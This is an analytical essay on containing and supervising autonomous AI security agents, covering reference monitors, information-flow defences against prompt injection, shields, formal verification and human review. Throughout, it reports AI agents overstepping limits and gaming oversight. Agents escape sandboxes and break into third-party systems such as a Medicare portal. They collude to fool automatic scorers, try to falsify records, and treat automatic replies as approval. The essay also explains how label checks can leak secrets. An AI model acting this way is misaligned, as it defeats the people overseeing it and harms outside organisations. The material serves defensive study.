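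METR judged that Sol was not far beyond other leading models, partly because of the long-term trend. That seems reasonable, but it means Sol's result isn't independent evidence for the trend. The tasks also differ from security work. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* quotes METR's own list of differences, including that no task involves other autonomous agents and that very few punish mistakes. The hospital's agent faces an intruder who reacts to it, and one wrong command could lock staff out of a system they need.

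### Failures that nobody expected

Experts have recently been wrong about both what agents can do and what they will do. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, AISI spent five months building the Zero Energy test and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it. GPT-6.2 Astra solved it on the first attempt, and its fastest run cost about $50.

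Ajeya Cotra, one of the outside investigators of the July attack, later wrote that her initial idea of it had been fundamentally incorrect. She had assumed that a few agents escaped separately, and that reports of agents leaving notes for one another might be a misunderstanding. She had also expected the agents to be looking for the answers to their tasks, but they already had a way to get those, and most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. She was also surprised that agents gave up their own chance of success to help the group and tried to falsify their own records.

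Most of these surprises involved agents working together, whereas Cotra had first pictured separate agents that each failed alone. An expert who reasons this way assumes independence, as the formula for the upper limit does. Cotra now thinks that within six months, agents will probably be able to keep a hidden copy of themselves running inside an AI company. Her earlier mistakes are a reason to take such possibilities seriously, but not a reason to trust her six-month estimate.

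A test produces a rate only for the failures that somebody thought to count. AISI designed its supply-chain test around attacks that had already happened, and told Help Net Security's readers, in a passage quoted there, that spotting new kinds of failure remains an open problem. Statistics can help a little. In 1953 the statistician I. J. Good published an estimate, which he credited to Alan Turing, of the probability that the next observation will be of a kind never seen before:

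number of kinds seen exactly once / number of observations

If testers record four kinds of misconduct that each occurred exactly once in 1,000 runs, the chance that the next run reveals a new kind is about 0.4%. This estimate again needs independent runs under realistic conditions, as well as graders who recognise a new kind of misconduct when they see it. Souly and colleagues found that their software sometimes missed Astra's remarks about the simulation because the model reasoned so differently from earlier ones.

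A cleaner record can be a bad sign. METR was somewhat reassured that Sol misbehaved so openly, because OpenAI had caught the misconduct and shared it. METR wrote in June that if later models showed much less misconduct, it might become more worried that they had learned to evade detection. Astra's record is cleaner than Sol's, but its reasoning is harder to monitor, and a count of failures alone can't settle whether that worry applies to it.

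## Bounding an agent without understanding it

An operator can often make it impossible for an agent to leave its scope, even if no test can show that the agent wouldn't try. If the scaffold blocks the model's command to isolate a workstation, the workstation stays connected, whatever computation produced the command.

### Checking every request

In a 1972 report for the US Air Force, James Anderson described the reference monitor, a program that stands between users and everything they might use and compares each request with a list of permissions. It has to check every request, its users must be unable to alter it, and it has to be small enough for people to examine completely. Applied to an agent, the idea gives a short argument:

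1. The agent can affect other systems only by sending requests to the monitor.
2. The monitor carries out only requests whose effects lie within a set B.
3. The agent can't alter the monitor or its list of permissions.
4. So the agent's effects lie within B.

None of the premises is about the agent's policy, so the argument holds even if nobody understands the model. But somebody has to make sure the premises are true of the actual computers, which is why Anderson wanted the monitor to be small.

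Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder published design principles for such systems in 1975. One, least privilege, keeps B as small as the task allows. Another is to refuse anything that hasn't been explicitly permitted. AISI told GPT-6 Astra to follow that rule, which made attacks outside its scope much rarer but didn't end them. A working monitor that forwarded connections only to the listed networks would have stopped the remaining attempts.

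Least privilege is harder to apply to an agent than to an ordinary program because nobody knows beforehand which machines an investigation will involve. If the hospital's agent may isolate any of 400 office machines, it could disconnect all 400 in one night. The monitor could instead grant permission for each alert separately, covering the machine that raised it and at most two others. An agent that handles five alerts a night could then isolate at most fifteen machines, however badly it reasons. The drawback is that the agent can isolate only three machines per alert, even when an intruder has taken over thirty.

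### Harmless permissions that add up to a leak

Suppose a company's agent is allowed to read the customer table so it can answer customers, write to the sales team's shared folder so it can leave notes, and publish that folder on the company's website so it can keep the public price list up to date. If the agent copies the customer table into the folder and then publishes the folder, it leaks the table without exceeding its permissions, and a monitor that checks one request at a time would approve every step.

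Staff can't review every possible sequence of actions in advance, because twenty permissions give 8,000 sequences of three actions and 64 million of six. Removing permissions has limits too. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that an agent in a sandbox that permits email can still send out sensitive data in a plausible message.

Information-flow control attaches labels to the data, and the labels travel with it. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, describe labels that list the people who may read a document. When an agent combines two documents, only people who may read both may read the result:

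readers(x combined with y) = readers(x) ∩ readers(y)

The monitor can then enforce a single rule, that data may go to a place only if everyone who can see that place may read the data. Only the sales team may read the customer table and only the sales team can see the folder, so the monitor permits the copy. Publishing the folder afterwards would show the customer data to everyone, so the monitor refuses. If the agent publishes the folder first, the monitor refuses the copy instead. The agent can still publish the price list whenever the folder contains no customer data.

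Labels can also record whether data comes from a trusted source. This helps against prompt injection, an attack in which an agent obeys instructions hidden in text that it was only supposed to read. In an example from Costa and colleagues, an email tells an agent to forward the top message in the mailbox to a stranger. Their system, FIDES, blocks consequential actions, such as sending mail to an outside address, once the model has read untrusted text. With suitable policies, FIDES stopped every injection attack in AgentDojo, a standard set of simulated office, banking and travel tasks. With policies enforced and OpenAI's o1 as the model, it also completed 16% more tasks than a basic agent, because it can hide untrusted text from the model until the task requires it.

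### Planning before reading

CaMeL, a design that Google DeepMind published in 2025, also separates trusted instructions from untrusted data. A privileged model reads the user's request and writes a plan as a short program, without seeing any untrusted documents. A quarantined model with no tools reads the documents and fills in values such as a name or an address. An interpreter runs the plan, labels each value with its source and permitted readers, and checks every tool call against a policy. A malicious email can therefore change a value, but it can't add a step to the plan. According to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025), CaMeL eliminates nearly all the attacks in AgentDojo while completing about as many tasks as other systems.

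*The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) reports a less favourable result from rerunning CaMeL on the banking tasks. With the policy checks off and no attacks, CaMeL completed 67% of runs with one model and 71% with another. With the checks on, it completed 37.5% with either model. No attack succeeded with the checks on, but even with them off, only 5 of 622 completed attack runs achieved the attacker's goal. In about two thirds of the task and attack combinations, the attack needed a tool that would never appear in the user's plan.

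The policy checks reduced the number of completed tasks by nearly half and stopped fewer than 1% of the attacks. That percentage may understate their value, because the benchmark's attacks are fixed, whereas an intruder who found one of the five that work would repeat it. In two of the five, the user asked the agent to follow a file's instructions precisely. The privileged model wrote a plan that matched each possible instruction to a tool, which let the attacker choose the tools.

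Labels protect data only as far as the system tracks them. Suppose a plan sets a variable to "rich", changes it to "poor" if a secret account balance is low, and then emails a stranger if the variable is still "rich". When the balance is high, the plan skips the change, so CaMeL never labels the variable as secret, and the email reveals that the balance is high. Garby and colleagues found another leak in the code that restarts a failed plan, which lies outside the labelled part of the system. Whether a check blocks an attempt reveals one yes-or-no fact about the secret, so an attacker who can make twenty attempts could work out any balance up to about a million dollars, to the dollar.

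Garby and colleagues therefore built an agent in a language that labels every value, and gave a computer-checked proof of a property called noninterference. If the agent runs twice with different secrets, everything an outsider can see has the same probabilities both times, apart from whether the run finishes. With GPT-5.2 as its model, the agent completed 75% of the banking tasks without attacks, and across three models it resisted all but 2 of 1,296 attacks. Both successful attacks came from the same case, in which the user told the agent to follow a file's payment instructions and the attacker had replaced the file's contents. Because the user had authorised the agent to trust that file, no rule about the flow of information could prevent the payment without also forbidding the task.

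The hospital's agent has a similar difficulty every night. It can't finish its plan before it reads the logs, because one log entry determines what it should look at next, and an intruder writes some of the entries. But the plan can contain branches. If the quarantined model answers ten yes-or-no questions about the logs, an intruder who controls every answer can choose among at most 1,024 paths. The privileged model wrote all of these paths before reading anything from the intruder, so a program can check each one in advance. However, an agent restricted in this way can't change its plan to follow a new idea halfway through an investigation, and that ability is much of the reason for using a language model.

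### Rules about a whole plan

Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, add such a check to CaMeL. Their program translates the plan into a diagram of states and steps and gives it to a model checker, which explores every path and reports any that breaks a rule. One rule for a security team is that the agent must eventually resolve or escalate any incident ticket it opens:

AG(ticket opened ⇒ AF(ticket resolved or escalated))

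AG means "in every state on every path", and AF means "eventually on every path". CaMeL's policies can't naturally express this rule, because they examine one tool call at a time and a plan breaks the rule by omitting a call. Undecidability doesn't prevent the check, because the plans use a restricted language and the checker may reject some safe plans.

Nikolaou and colleagues wrote seven rules for a simulated security analyst and seven plans that each broke one of them. Their checker caught all seven, and a simplified version of CaMeL caught one. They had chosen the rules to go beyond what CaMeL can express, so the result is weak evidence of how often real plans are unsafe. The new check also can't replace CaMeL's, because it reproduces only 22 of CaMeL's 28 policies for the AgentDojo tools. The other six depend on facts that nobody knows until the plan runs, such as who can currently open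 a shared file.

One of the seven rules is weaker than its description, which requires a human to approve strong actions such as isolating a machine. The formula only requires that the agent has asked for approval. The plan given as the safe example asks for approval and isolates the machine in the next line, without checking the answer. This is safe only if the request makes the program wait until somebody agrees. A model checker would accept an agent that asks and then goes ahead regardless, much as Astra did when it treated an automatic reply as permission.

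### Shields for trained policies

An agent trained by reinforcement learning, such as the defenders in CybORG, doesn't write a plan that anyone could check. It picks one action at a time from a fixed list. A shield removes the forbidden actions from the list before the agent picks. If A(s) is the set of permitted actions in situation s, the shielded policy is

π′(a | s) = π(a | s) / Σ π(b | s), summed over every b in A(s)

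for the permitted actions, and 0 for the rest. Suppose a policy gives a probability of 70% to isolating the hospital's last working login server, 20% to restoring a workstation and 10% to waiting. The shield removes the first action, and the other two rise to 67% and 33%.

The shield also has to look ahead. Suppose the hospital has two login servers and needs at least one available at all times, but either may restart without warning. Isolating the first while both are running breaks no rule yet, but the second might then restart and leave the hospital with none. To prevent this, a program starts with all the situations that satisfy the rule and removes those in which every action could lead outside the set. It repeats this until there are none left to remove. The shield permits an action if all its possible results are in the remaining set.

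*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) stresses that a shield needs no information about how the learning algorithm works, and reports that shielding also improved what the agents learned in most experiments. The main drawback of shielding is that someone must supply an approximate model of when each action is unsafe. If the staff forget to include the login servers' automatic restarts in that model, the shield will permit the isolation.

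The defender that Zhang and colleagues built restricts its policies in a similar way, so it can't take drastic action before gathering evidence. It learns the permitted steps from past network records, which saves the staff a lot of work. But any mistakes in the records or the learning carry over into the bound, so somebody still needs to review the list of permitted steps.

### Guaranteed safe AI

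In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) propose extending this kind of guarantee to much more capable systems. Their proposal has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect the world. A specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a proof that the AI satisfies the specification according to the world model, or at least a reliable upper limit on the probability that it doesn't. The guarantee could hold even if nobody can interpret the AI. People wouldn't have to understand the proof either, because a program of a few hundred lines can check it.

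They argue that tests alone can't give such confidence, since an adversary may be better than the testers at finding dangerous inputs. They accept that the world model will sometimes be wrong. If it is wrong with a probability of at most ε at each step, a guarantee over n steps holds with a probability of at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ

If the world model is wrong about one step in a thousand, the guaranteed probability that an agent stays safe through a night of 1,000 actions is only 37%. To raise that to 99%, the model could be wrong about only one step in 100,000. Dalrymple and colleagues mention the option of verifying an AI for a short period at a time.

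Critics doubt that anyone can supply the first two parts. Dickson, in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, argues that a proof applies to symbols, not to the world. Engineers proved properties of the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars, but had no proof that the landing would succeed. Dickson also thinks that the most serious threats from AI involve people, whom nobody can model precisely. Zac Hatfield-Dodds argues in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that the approach moves the problem to the world model, whose accuracy somebody still has to establish. He would rather spend the time asking directly what could go wrong.

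Harm is just as hard to specify. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that "harm" is vague, and that a measurable substitute may stop tracking it once a capable system optimises for the substitute. They expect early successes to come from proving much narrower specifications, such as that nobody can log in to a machine without the right credentials.

A reader's comment on Dickson's essay applies the objection to networks. A programmer might prove that her program does what she wants and resists attack, but not that its ordinary-looking requests will never trigger an unknown flaw in a database server elsewhere on the internet. To specify that property, she would have to know the flaws of every system the program might contact.

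*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* argues that a world model has to be sound but doesn't have to be exact. For example, a model can correctly put a temperature below 50 degrees without predicting its exact value. This answers the comment about the database server, but it greatly limits what one can prove. A sound model of an office network could assume that any machine that receives data from the agent might then do anything at all. That model is sound whatever flaws the machines contain. If no data can get from the office network to the wards by any route, one can use the model to prove that the agent won't disrupt the wards. But one can prove hardly anything about the office machines the agent works on, so the guarantee mostly amounts to isolating the office network from the wards.

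The reply's idea of a backup controller seems more useful for the hospital. An advanced system may act freely as long as a simple, trusted system can recover from any situation it enters. The hospital then needs a list of what it can undo, not a definition of harm. Staff can reconnect an isolated workstation within minutes, but they can't restore a database without a copy. They also can't recall a customer table once it has been published, so leaks need a separate rule.

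*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* accepts that the approach suits well-understood systems, such as electrical grids, better than systems that depend on what individual people do. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes that agents learn formally analysable world models, so that people don't have to write them by hand. For now, the critics seem right about an agent that works on an open network, where the outcome depends on what an intruder does. Their objections are much weaker against proofs about a small barrier that engineers design themselves.

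Steve Omohundro, who co-wrote *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, defended roughly this narrower aim in his replies to Dickson. He wants to prove that computers, cryptography and other infrastructure can withstand attacks by AI. An untrusted AI could design the infrastructure if it also supplied a proof that a trusted program could check.

### When the agent can attack the barrier

A security agent is usually confined by software, and it is good at finding flaws in software. Unlike an AI that designs proteins, it probably gets better at escaping its sandbox as it gets better at its job, so a sandbox that held one model may not hold its successor. GPT-6 Astra, for example, got from a browser to the host computer, even though browsers have their own sandboxes.

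Engineers can respond by making the barrier small and proving it correct. The best-known example is seL4, the core of an operating system, whose developers proved that its code matches its specification. Few systems have such proofs because they have taken so much expert labour, though *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* predicts that with AI they will need much less. Dalrymple and colleagues note that attackers have still broken into formally verified systems through physical properties of the hardware. seL4 also enforces whatever permissions its owner sets, even if the owner chose them carelessly.

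The failures of 2026 violated different premises of the argument for a reference monitor. OpenAI had put its agents in a sandbox before the attack on Hugging Face, but the agents got past it. Just Security's *AI-Cyber Operations* describes how the models found and exploited numerous previously unknown flaws and broke into third parties' systems. Anthropic disclosed in July that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured cybersecurity tests, in which the barrier permitted more than its owners intended.

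AISI counted 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs. In at least one of its cyber tests, AISI deliberately gave the agents internet access and relied only on instructions to keep them within scope. Instructions work only if the agent follows them, so they don't bound what it can do.

Juhan Lepassaar, who heads the EU's cybersecurity agency, thinks fears of agents escaping human control are overstated. In ERR News' *EU cybersecurity chief*, he says that people set the parameters agents work within, and that in these incidents somebody had been careless, made a design error or given the agent too much freedom. He also says the companies have all the tools they need to control their systems, and suspects their warnings are partly an attempt to shift responsibility.

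His description fits the Anthropic and AISI cases well, because a company can correct a wrong setting and a tester can cut off internet access. The description fits the OpenAI case less well, because the company had tried to contain its agents and didn't know about the flaws they used. Calling this a design error because people wrote the flawed software would make every successful break-in a design error, and the description would no longer help anyone decide what to change. A checklist can catch a wrong setting but not an unknown flaw, which calls for a barrier that doesn't depend on the flawed software.

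Lepassaar also treats human error and loss of control as alternatives, although the first can cause the second. Nobody at OpenAI told the agents to attack Hugging Face or directed the attack while it was going on. His strongest point is about responsibility. A company that can't build a sandbox that holds a particular agent can run the agent on computers with no outside connection, or not run it. Those options are realistic for a laboratory that only wants to test a model, but the hospital bought its agent to protect machines that are in use, and the agent can't do that without being connected to them.

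## Human supervisors and agents that act at machine speed

A hospital that keeps its agent connected to working machines can still put it under human oversight, meaning that people can follow, approve, stop or reverse what it does. Each of these takes time, and the agent may finish an action before anyone has read what it is about to do.

### Approving, stopping and reviewing

With prior approval, often called having a human in the loop, the agent proposes each action and waits for somebody to agree to it. With supervision, or a human on the loop, the agent acts by itself while somebody watches and can stop it. The difference matters most when that person is asleep or busy, because an agent that needs approval then does nothing, while a supervised agent carries on. With review, somebody reads the transcript after the run and corrects whatever can still be corrected.

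A power to stop the agent is useful only if

time to notice + time to decide + time to stop < time the action takes

Suppose the head of security needs 20 seconds to notice a problem, 30 to decide and 5 to stop the agent. She can interrupt an agent that spends ten minutes copying a database, but not one that deletes a table in a second. To prevent the deletion, she has to require approval beforehand. Isolating a workstation also takes about a second, but she can reconnect it, so a review the next morning may be enough.

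### How many reviewers an agent needs

If an agent takes *a* actions an hour and a person needs *t* seconds to check each one, the hospital needs *a* × *t* / 3,600 reviewers at a time. For 10,000 actions an hour at five seconds each, that is 13.9, so 14 people would have to work without a pause. To cover nights and weekends too, the hospital would need about 62 employees working 38 hours a week.

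Fourteen reviewers are also too few if the actions arrive irregularly. With random arrivals and review times that vary widely around five seconds, a standard queueing formula gives an average wait of about 43 seconds before a review starts. With sixteen reviewers, the wait falls to about one second. But five seconds is only enough to read a command. If reviewers take a minute to look up the login records as well, the hospital needs 167 reviewers on duty at once.

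The hospital could check a random 1% of the actions, which would take one person about eight minutes an hour. If the agent breaks a minor rule 300 times, the reviewer has a 95% chance of seeing at least one violation. If it deletes one database, she has a 1% chance of seeing the deletion, and the data will already be gone. Sampling also breaks up sequences. The company whose agent copies the customer table into a shared folder and then publishes the folder would find both steps in its sample only once in 10,000 times.

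Reviewing actions in groups keeps such sequences together. Four reviewers could keep up if each group held fifty actions and took a minute to review. But they would have little more than a second per action, so in practice they would read a summary, probably written by a model, that may omit the action that matters. Grouping also works poorly when actions need approval in advance. An agent investigating an intrusion chooses its tenth query after seeing the results of the first nine, so a reviewer who approves all fifty beforehand is approving actions the agent has not yet chosen.

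A third option is to have a program flag suspicious actions for a person to review. If it wrongly flags 1% of harmless actions, it raises a hundred false alarms an hour, which gives one reviewer 36 seconds for each. But if the agent does something harmful once a day, the reviewer will see about 2,400 false alarms for each real one, assuming the program flags the real one at all.

### Why attentive people miss errors

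In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described what happens to people who watch over automatic systems in factories and aircraft. Designers automate what they can and leave the operator to monitor the machine and do the remaining tasks. But experiments had shown that even motivated people can't stay attentive for more than about half an hour when hardly anything happens. Operators who seldom act also lose their skills, although they need more skill than usual when they take over, because something has already gone wrong. And if a computer decides faster than a person can, the person can't check its decisions as it makes them and can only judge whether they look acceptable.

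If the agent deals with 99 of every 100 alerts, the hospital's analysts practise on very few cases, and those are the hardest. The hospital could give analysts some routine alerts to handle without the agent, much as airlines have pilots practise flying by hand. This would take up some of the time the agent was meant to save.

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated aid instead of checking for oneself. In 1999 Skitka, Mosier and Burdick gave students a simulated flying task, some with an aid that was usually right and some without. When the aid failed to announce an event, students who had it were more likely to miss the event than students who didn't. They also followed the aid's wrong advice even though their other instruments showed that it was wrong. A security analyst can similarly miss an attack by assuming that the network is safe because the agent has raised no alert,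 or follow bad advice by approving an agent's recommendation to isolate a machine without opening the logs.

### Whether explanations help people catch errors

Giving an agent's reasons may not help people catch its errors. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal et al., 2021) tested this with people who judged whether reviews of beers and books were positive and answered questions from a law-school admission test, with help from an AI about as accurate as they were. The AI's help improved their results, but adding explanations didn't improve them further. The explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether or not it was correct.

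Accepting more of an agent's decisions can even raise a team's accuracy while making it worse at catching errors. Suppose an agent is right about 900 of 1,000 alerts. Without explanations, an analyst accepts 90% of its correct decisions and half of its wrong ones, so together they get 810 + 50 = 860 alerts right. With explanations, she accepts 95% of the correct decisions and 70% of the wrong ones. They now get 855 + 30 = 885 right, so the explanations would seem to have worked to a manager who looked only at accuracy, but 70 of the agent's mistakes go through instead of 50.

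*When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 measured effects from 106 experiments. On average, people working with an AI did worse than the better of the two alone, by about 0.23 standard deviations. The losses came mainly from tasks that required a decision. When people were better than the AI, the combination tended to do better than either alone, but when the AI was better, the combination tended to do worse than the AI alone. Whether the AI gave an explanation made no significant difference.

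This gives reason to doubt that an analyst will improve the decisions of an agent that already reads logs better than she does. However, the hospital wants a supervisor mainly to prevent rare disasters, and average performance on ordinary tasks is little evidence of how well a supervisor would do that. Few of these experiments included somebody trying to deceive the AI, as an intruder would.

Persuasive explanations may mislead security analysts. For *Too Much to Trust?*, Rastogi and colleagues (2025) surveyed 248 people and interviewed 24 about AI in security operations centres, where analysts monitor networks. Participants were willing to accept a less accurate system if its explanations seemed relevant and cited evidence. An agent that writes fluent reports will usually meet both conditions, even when it is wrong. The study recorded participants' stated preferences and did not measure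 how many errors they would have missed.

*LLMs in the SOC* (Singh et al., 2025) examined 3,090 queries that 45 analysts sent to a language model over ten months. The analysts mostly asked it to interpret commands or improve their writing, and they generally kept the important decisions for themselves. An analyst who uses a model this way starts with her own question and treats the answer as one piece of evidence. When an agent has already investigated the alert, she starts with its conclusion instead, and the laboratory results suggest that she will find it harder to disagree.

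### The military discussion

Dotterrer, Hauptman and colleagues (2026), in *Grand Challenges in Agentic AI for Cyber Operations*, describe a "control deficit" in military cyber operations, a growing gap between what agents can do and people's ability to use them responsibly. They work at the US Army's Cyber Institute and based this view on three months of weekly expert discussions, not measurements. The deficit has four parts: technical weaknesses, operators' lack of trust, missing rules, and the risk that attackers benefit from every advance. They think each part makes the others worse. Operators don't trust agents they can't interpret, so their organisations delay adopting them. Without experience, officials write rules that are too strict or too lax. Meanwhile, adversaries adopt the same technology, which leaves less time to solve the technical problems.

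The link between trust and delay is doubtful, because companies in 2026 gave agents powerful tools without understanding them, and some of those agents attacked outsiders. Dotterrer and colleagues also cite research in which people trusted an agent more after its developers had given it a concept of the team's ethical code. More trust helps only if the agent is reliable, since an operator who trusts an unreliable agent is worse off than one who distrusts it.

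In an essay for West Point's Modern War Institute, Burak Oktenli describes an "authority gap" that arises when an autonomous system finishes an action before a human can intervene. The commander is then responsible for the consequences of a decision they didn't make. A US directive already requires that commanders be able to exercise appropriate human judgement over the use of force, but Oktenli objects that it provides no mechanism for this. He proposes a permission check outside the model, a pause before any high-stakes action, and human approval wherever the harm could be irreversible. If approval didn't arrive in time, the system would abort.

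Aborting is a sensible default for an attack, but a defender can also do harm by waiting. Yazdinejad, Karimipour and Nathwani (2026), in *Governing Machine-speed Cyber Defence*, give the example of a compromised electrical substation that a system may have to isolate within milliseconds, before failures spread through the grid. No human can approve that. Let p be the probability that an alert is real, D the damage an intruder would do while the agent waits, and W the cost of a mistaken isolation. The agent should then act without waiting if

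p × D > (1 − p) × W

Suppose p is 0.2 and D is $100,000. If W is $5,000 for a billing workstation, the agent should isolate it at once, because $20,000 is more than $4,000. If W is $500,000 for the surgeons' server during operations, the right-hand side is $400,000 and the agent should ask. The hospital can estimate W in advance, but p is much harder to know, particularly if the agent supplies it and an intruder has planted some of the evidence.

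Yazdinejad and colleagues propose that operators write an "autonomy envelope" listing what the system may do without approval, what it may never touch, how long its actions may last and what it does if its sensors fail. The system must also call in a human if it has acted for too long, its confidence is too low, the estimated risk is too high or the action could affect someone else's network. People then exercise most of their judgement while writing the envelope, when they have weeks instead of milliseconds. This is workable for isolating a substation, where engineers know most of the possible actions beforehand. The confidence threshold is the weakest part, because an agent that has confidently misread the situation won't call in a human.

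Hill and Blair expect commanders to receive AI plans whose merits they can't see, and to have too little time in wartime to check the AI's explanations. They compare such a commander to William Sherman in 1863, when Ulysses Grant planned to march on Vicksburg through enemy territory without a protected supply line. Sherman expected the campaign to fail, but he obeyed, and the city fell. Commanders might similarly end up carrying out an AI's plans, although the usual worry is about AIs that carry out human orders.

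Sherman knew Grant and had reasons to trust him. An AI can also build up a track record, but the plans that commanders most need help with may be unlike any earlier ones. Hill and Blair also cite a simulated crisis over Taiwan in which leaders hesitated to act on AI recommendations and slowed down to question the system's logic. A supervisor who can't judge an answer on its merits may accept too much, as people did in the laboratory, or lose time, as these leaders did, depending on how much is at stake and how much she trusts machines.

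### Whether human judgement is any easier to explain

Kovite thinks commanders overestimate how well they can explain human decisions. In 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov decided that a warning of an American nuclear attack was false. He gave good reasons, including that nobody would start a nuclear war with only five missiles, but he also mentioned a funny feeling in his gut. Kovite suspects that the feeling influenced him more than the reasons did.

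Her example from Kunduz, Afghanistan, in 2015 shows that oversight can fail even when a second person asks the right question. Before an American gunship fired on a hospital, one of its crew asked whether the people outside might be civilians. The person on the ground answered that the Taliban controlled the compound, so the people there were hostile. He could have checked whether the crew had the right building, but he only repeated what he already believed. The strike killed about forty civilians.

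Kovite thinks a machine would be unlikely to reason in such a circle or to skip a reassessment when someone asks for one. She wrote this in 2019, and language models have since made it doubtful. In AISI's tests, GPT-6 Astra asked for permission and then often treated an automatic reply as approval. Her evidence is a good reason not to treat human reviewers as infallible, and to test them as well as the agents. It doesn't make the agents easier to supervise, because nobody can question an agent about 10,000 decisions an hour the way a commander can question a soldier about one.

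### What law and official guidance require

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires suppliers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Supervisors must be able to understand a system's capacities and limits, remain aware of automation bias, interpret the system's output correctly, override or reverse that output, and interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar. Another article requires organisations that use such systems to choose supervisors with the necessary competence, training and authority.

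These duties don't apply yet. According to The National Law Review, an amendment that took effect in July moved their start from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for some high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for others. The Act excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes. It treats safety components of critical infrastructure as high-risk, but according to its preamble, these don't include components meant solely for cybersecurity, so Article 14 probably doesn't cover the hospital's agent.

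Article 14 sets no limit on how fast a supervised system may act. A supplier could give the head of security a stop button and training on automation bias, and the agent could still delete a database table before she reached the button. But the article also says that oversight should match the system's risks, autonomy and context, and a regulator could interpret that as requiring human approval in advance for actions that can't be stopped in time.

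Government guidance is more general. In May 2026 the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), Australia's cybersecurity and electronic-intelligence agency, told organisations that use AI for cyber defence that human oversight remains essential. It warned that a badly designed system can give attackers a way in through excessive access, untrusted inputs or automated actions without adequate safeguards. The advice is sound but doesn't specify which of 10,000 actions the hospital should have a person review.

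The EU's Act doesn't cover systems that belong to the armed forces or an intelligence service, and outsiders may know very little about them. The legal scholar Ashley Deeks calls this a "double black box" in her 2025 book of that name, because the system is opaque even to its operators and the institution using it keeps its work secret. Legislators, courts and journalists normally find out about an agency's mistakes by asking its officials for reasons. The officials may not know why an opaque system acted as it did, and secrecy may keep outsiders from knowing that there is anything to ask about.

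Opening one of the boxes would leave the other closed. An agency could classify even a perfect explanation of its agent, and publishing everything about the agent would not make its model understandable. Deeks writes about governments, but a private company can also be the outer box. ČT24's *Austrálie zpřísní dohled nad umělou inteligencí, reaguje na incident spojený s OpenAI* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic told Australia's parliament in October 2026 that they could choose whether to disclose incidents caused by their agents. Both companies said they would welcome a legal duty to disclose them.

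### The Medicare portal

They were testifying because of an OpenAI agent assigned to research public spending on medicine. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the case from nearly a hundred pages of emails and text messages. The internal agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. Early on 19 June, Australian time, it tried and failed to get unpublished data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then turned to a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and found a way to make the server carry out instructions sent through the public page.

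The agent read parts of the server's program files and settings, created a small test file and retrieved unpublished data. The data were aggregate figures without personal information, according to Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA a decir* (2026), and OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records. The government's own systems didn't detect the activity. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said an investigation would look into why, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

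OpenAI discovered the access while reviewing billions of earlier training and evaluation runs. It had recorded the incident by 12 August and emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, on 10 September. The email went to an inbox for tips from the public, which staff checked once a day.

| Stage | Delay | What might have shortened it |
|---|---|---|
| From the access to OpenAI's record of it | 54 days | an alarm during the run |
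| From the record to the email | 29 days | a deadline for reporting |
| From the email to somebody reading it | 1½ days | a contact on duty at all hours |
| From reading it to informing the prime minister's office | about 8 days | a rule for passing on serious reports |

Oktenli proposes human approval for irreversible actions, but this might not have stopped the agent. The agent deleted nothing, and Oktenli lists collecting more sensor data among the reversible actions that a system may take by itself. A copy of unpublished data cannot be taken back, but the rule would have covered the Medicare case only if it had counted disclosure as irreversible. Even then, the scaffold would have had to detect that a request to a public web page was about to return unpublished data.

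Yazdinejad and colleagues would call in a human when an action affects an outside organisation or a shared system. A power company's defensive agent rarely takes such actions, but a research agent contacts outside systems all day, so the rule would require human review too often. If OpenAI ran the research agent from the United States, every request to an Australian website also crossed a border. Reviewers who had to approve every request would soon approve them without reading them.

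A narrower trigger might have worked. The agent had failed to get the data from one institution and then looked for another way to get such data. The scaffold could stop a run and call a person whenever an agent responds to a refusal by sending commands to a server instead of ordinary requests. Waiting would have done almost no harm, because there was no intruder to stop and nobody urgently needed the figures. Agents run into refusals constantly, though, and it is unclear how many false alarms this trigger would cause.

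The reviewer would also have needed the authority to let the agent read the files. An OpenAI employee could have stopped the agent but couldn't have given it that permission, because the files belonged to the Australian government. An agent acting on somebody else's system needs the owner's consent, even if the agent's operator has approved the action.

Later review eventually found the access. Staff could not have found it by reading transcripts, because spending five seconds on each of a billion runs would take about 800 working years. A program has to do most of the searching, and a program that can detect an intrusion in an old transcript can often detect one in a new transcript. OpenAI's strategy chief, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary committee in October that the company now monitors its models live during tests, with an alarm for unexpected use of the internet. According to Infobae,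 he said this was why OpenAI told the state of New South Wales about another improper access within 48 hours. If the alarm had existed in June and OpenAI had reported as quickly, Services Australia might have known within days instead of after 83 days.

The 29 days between the record and the email resulted from OpenAI's decision to wait, not from machine speed or opacity. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), OpenAI says it wanted to finish its investigation and give a detailed account, and that it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner. During that time, OpenAI knew of an exploitable flaw in a government server and the server's owner did not, so anyone else who found the flaw could have used it too.

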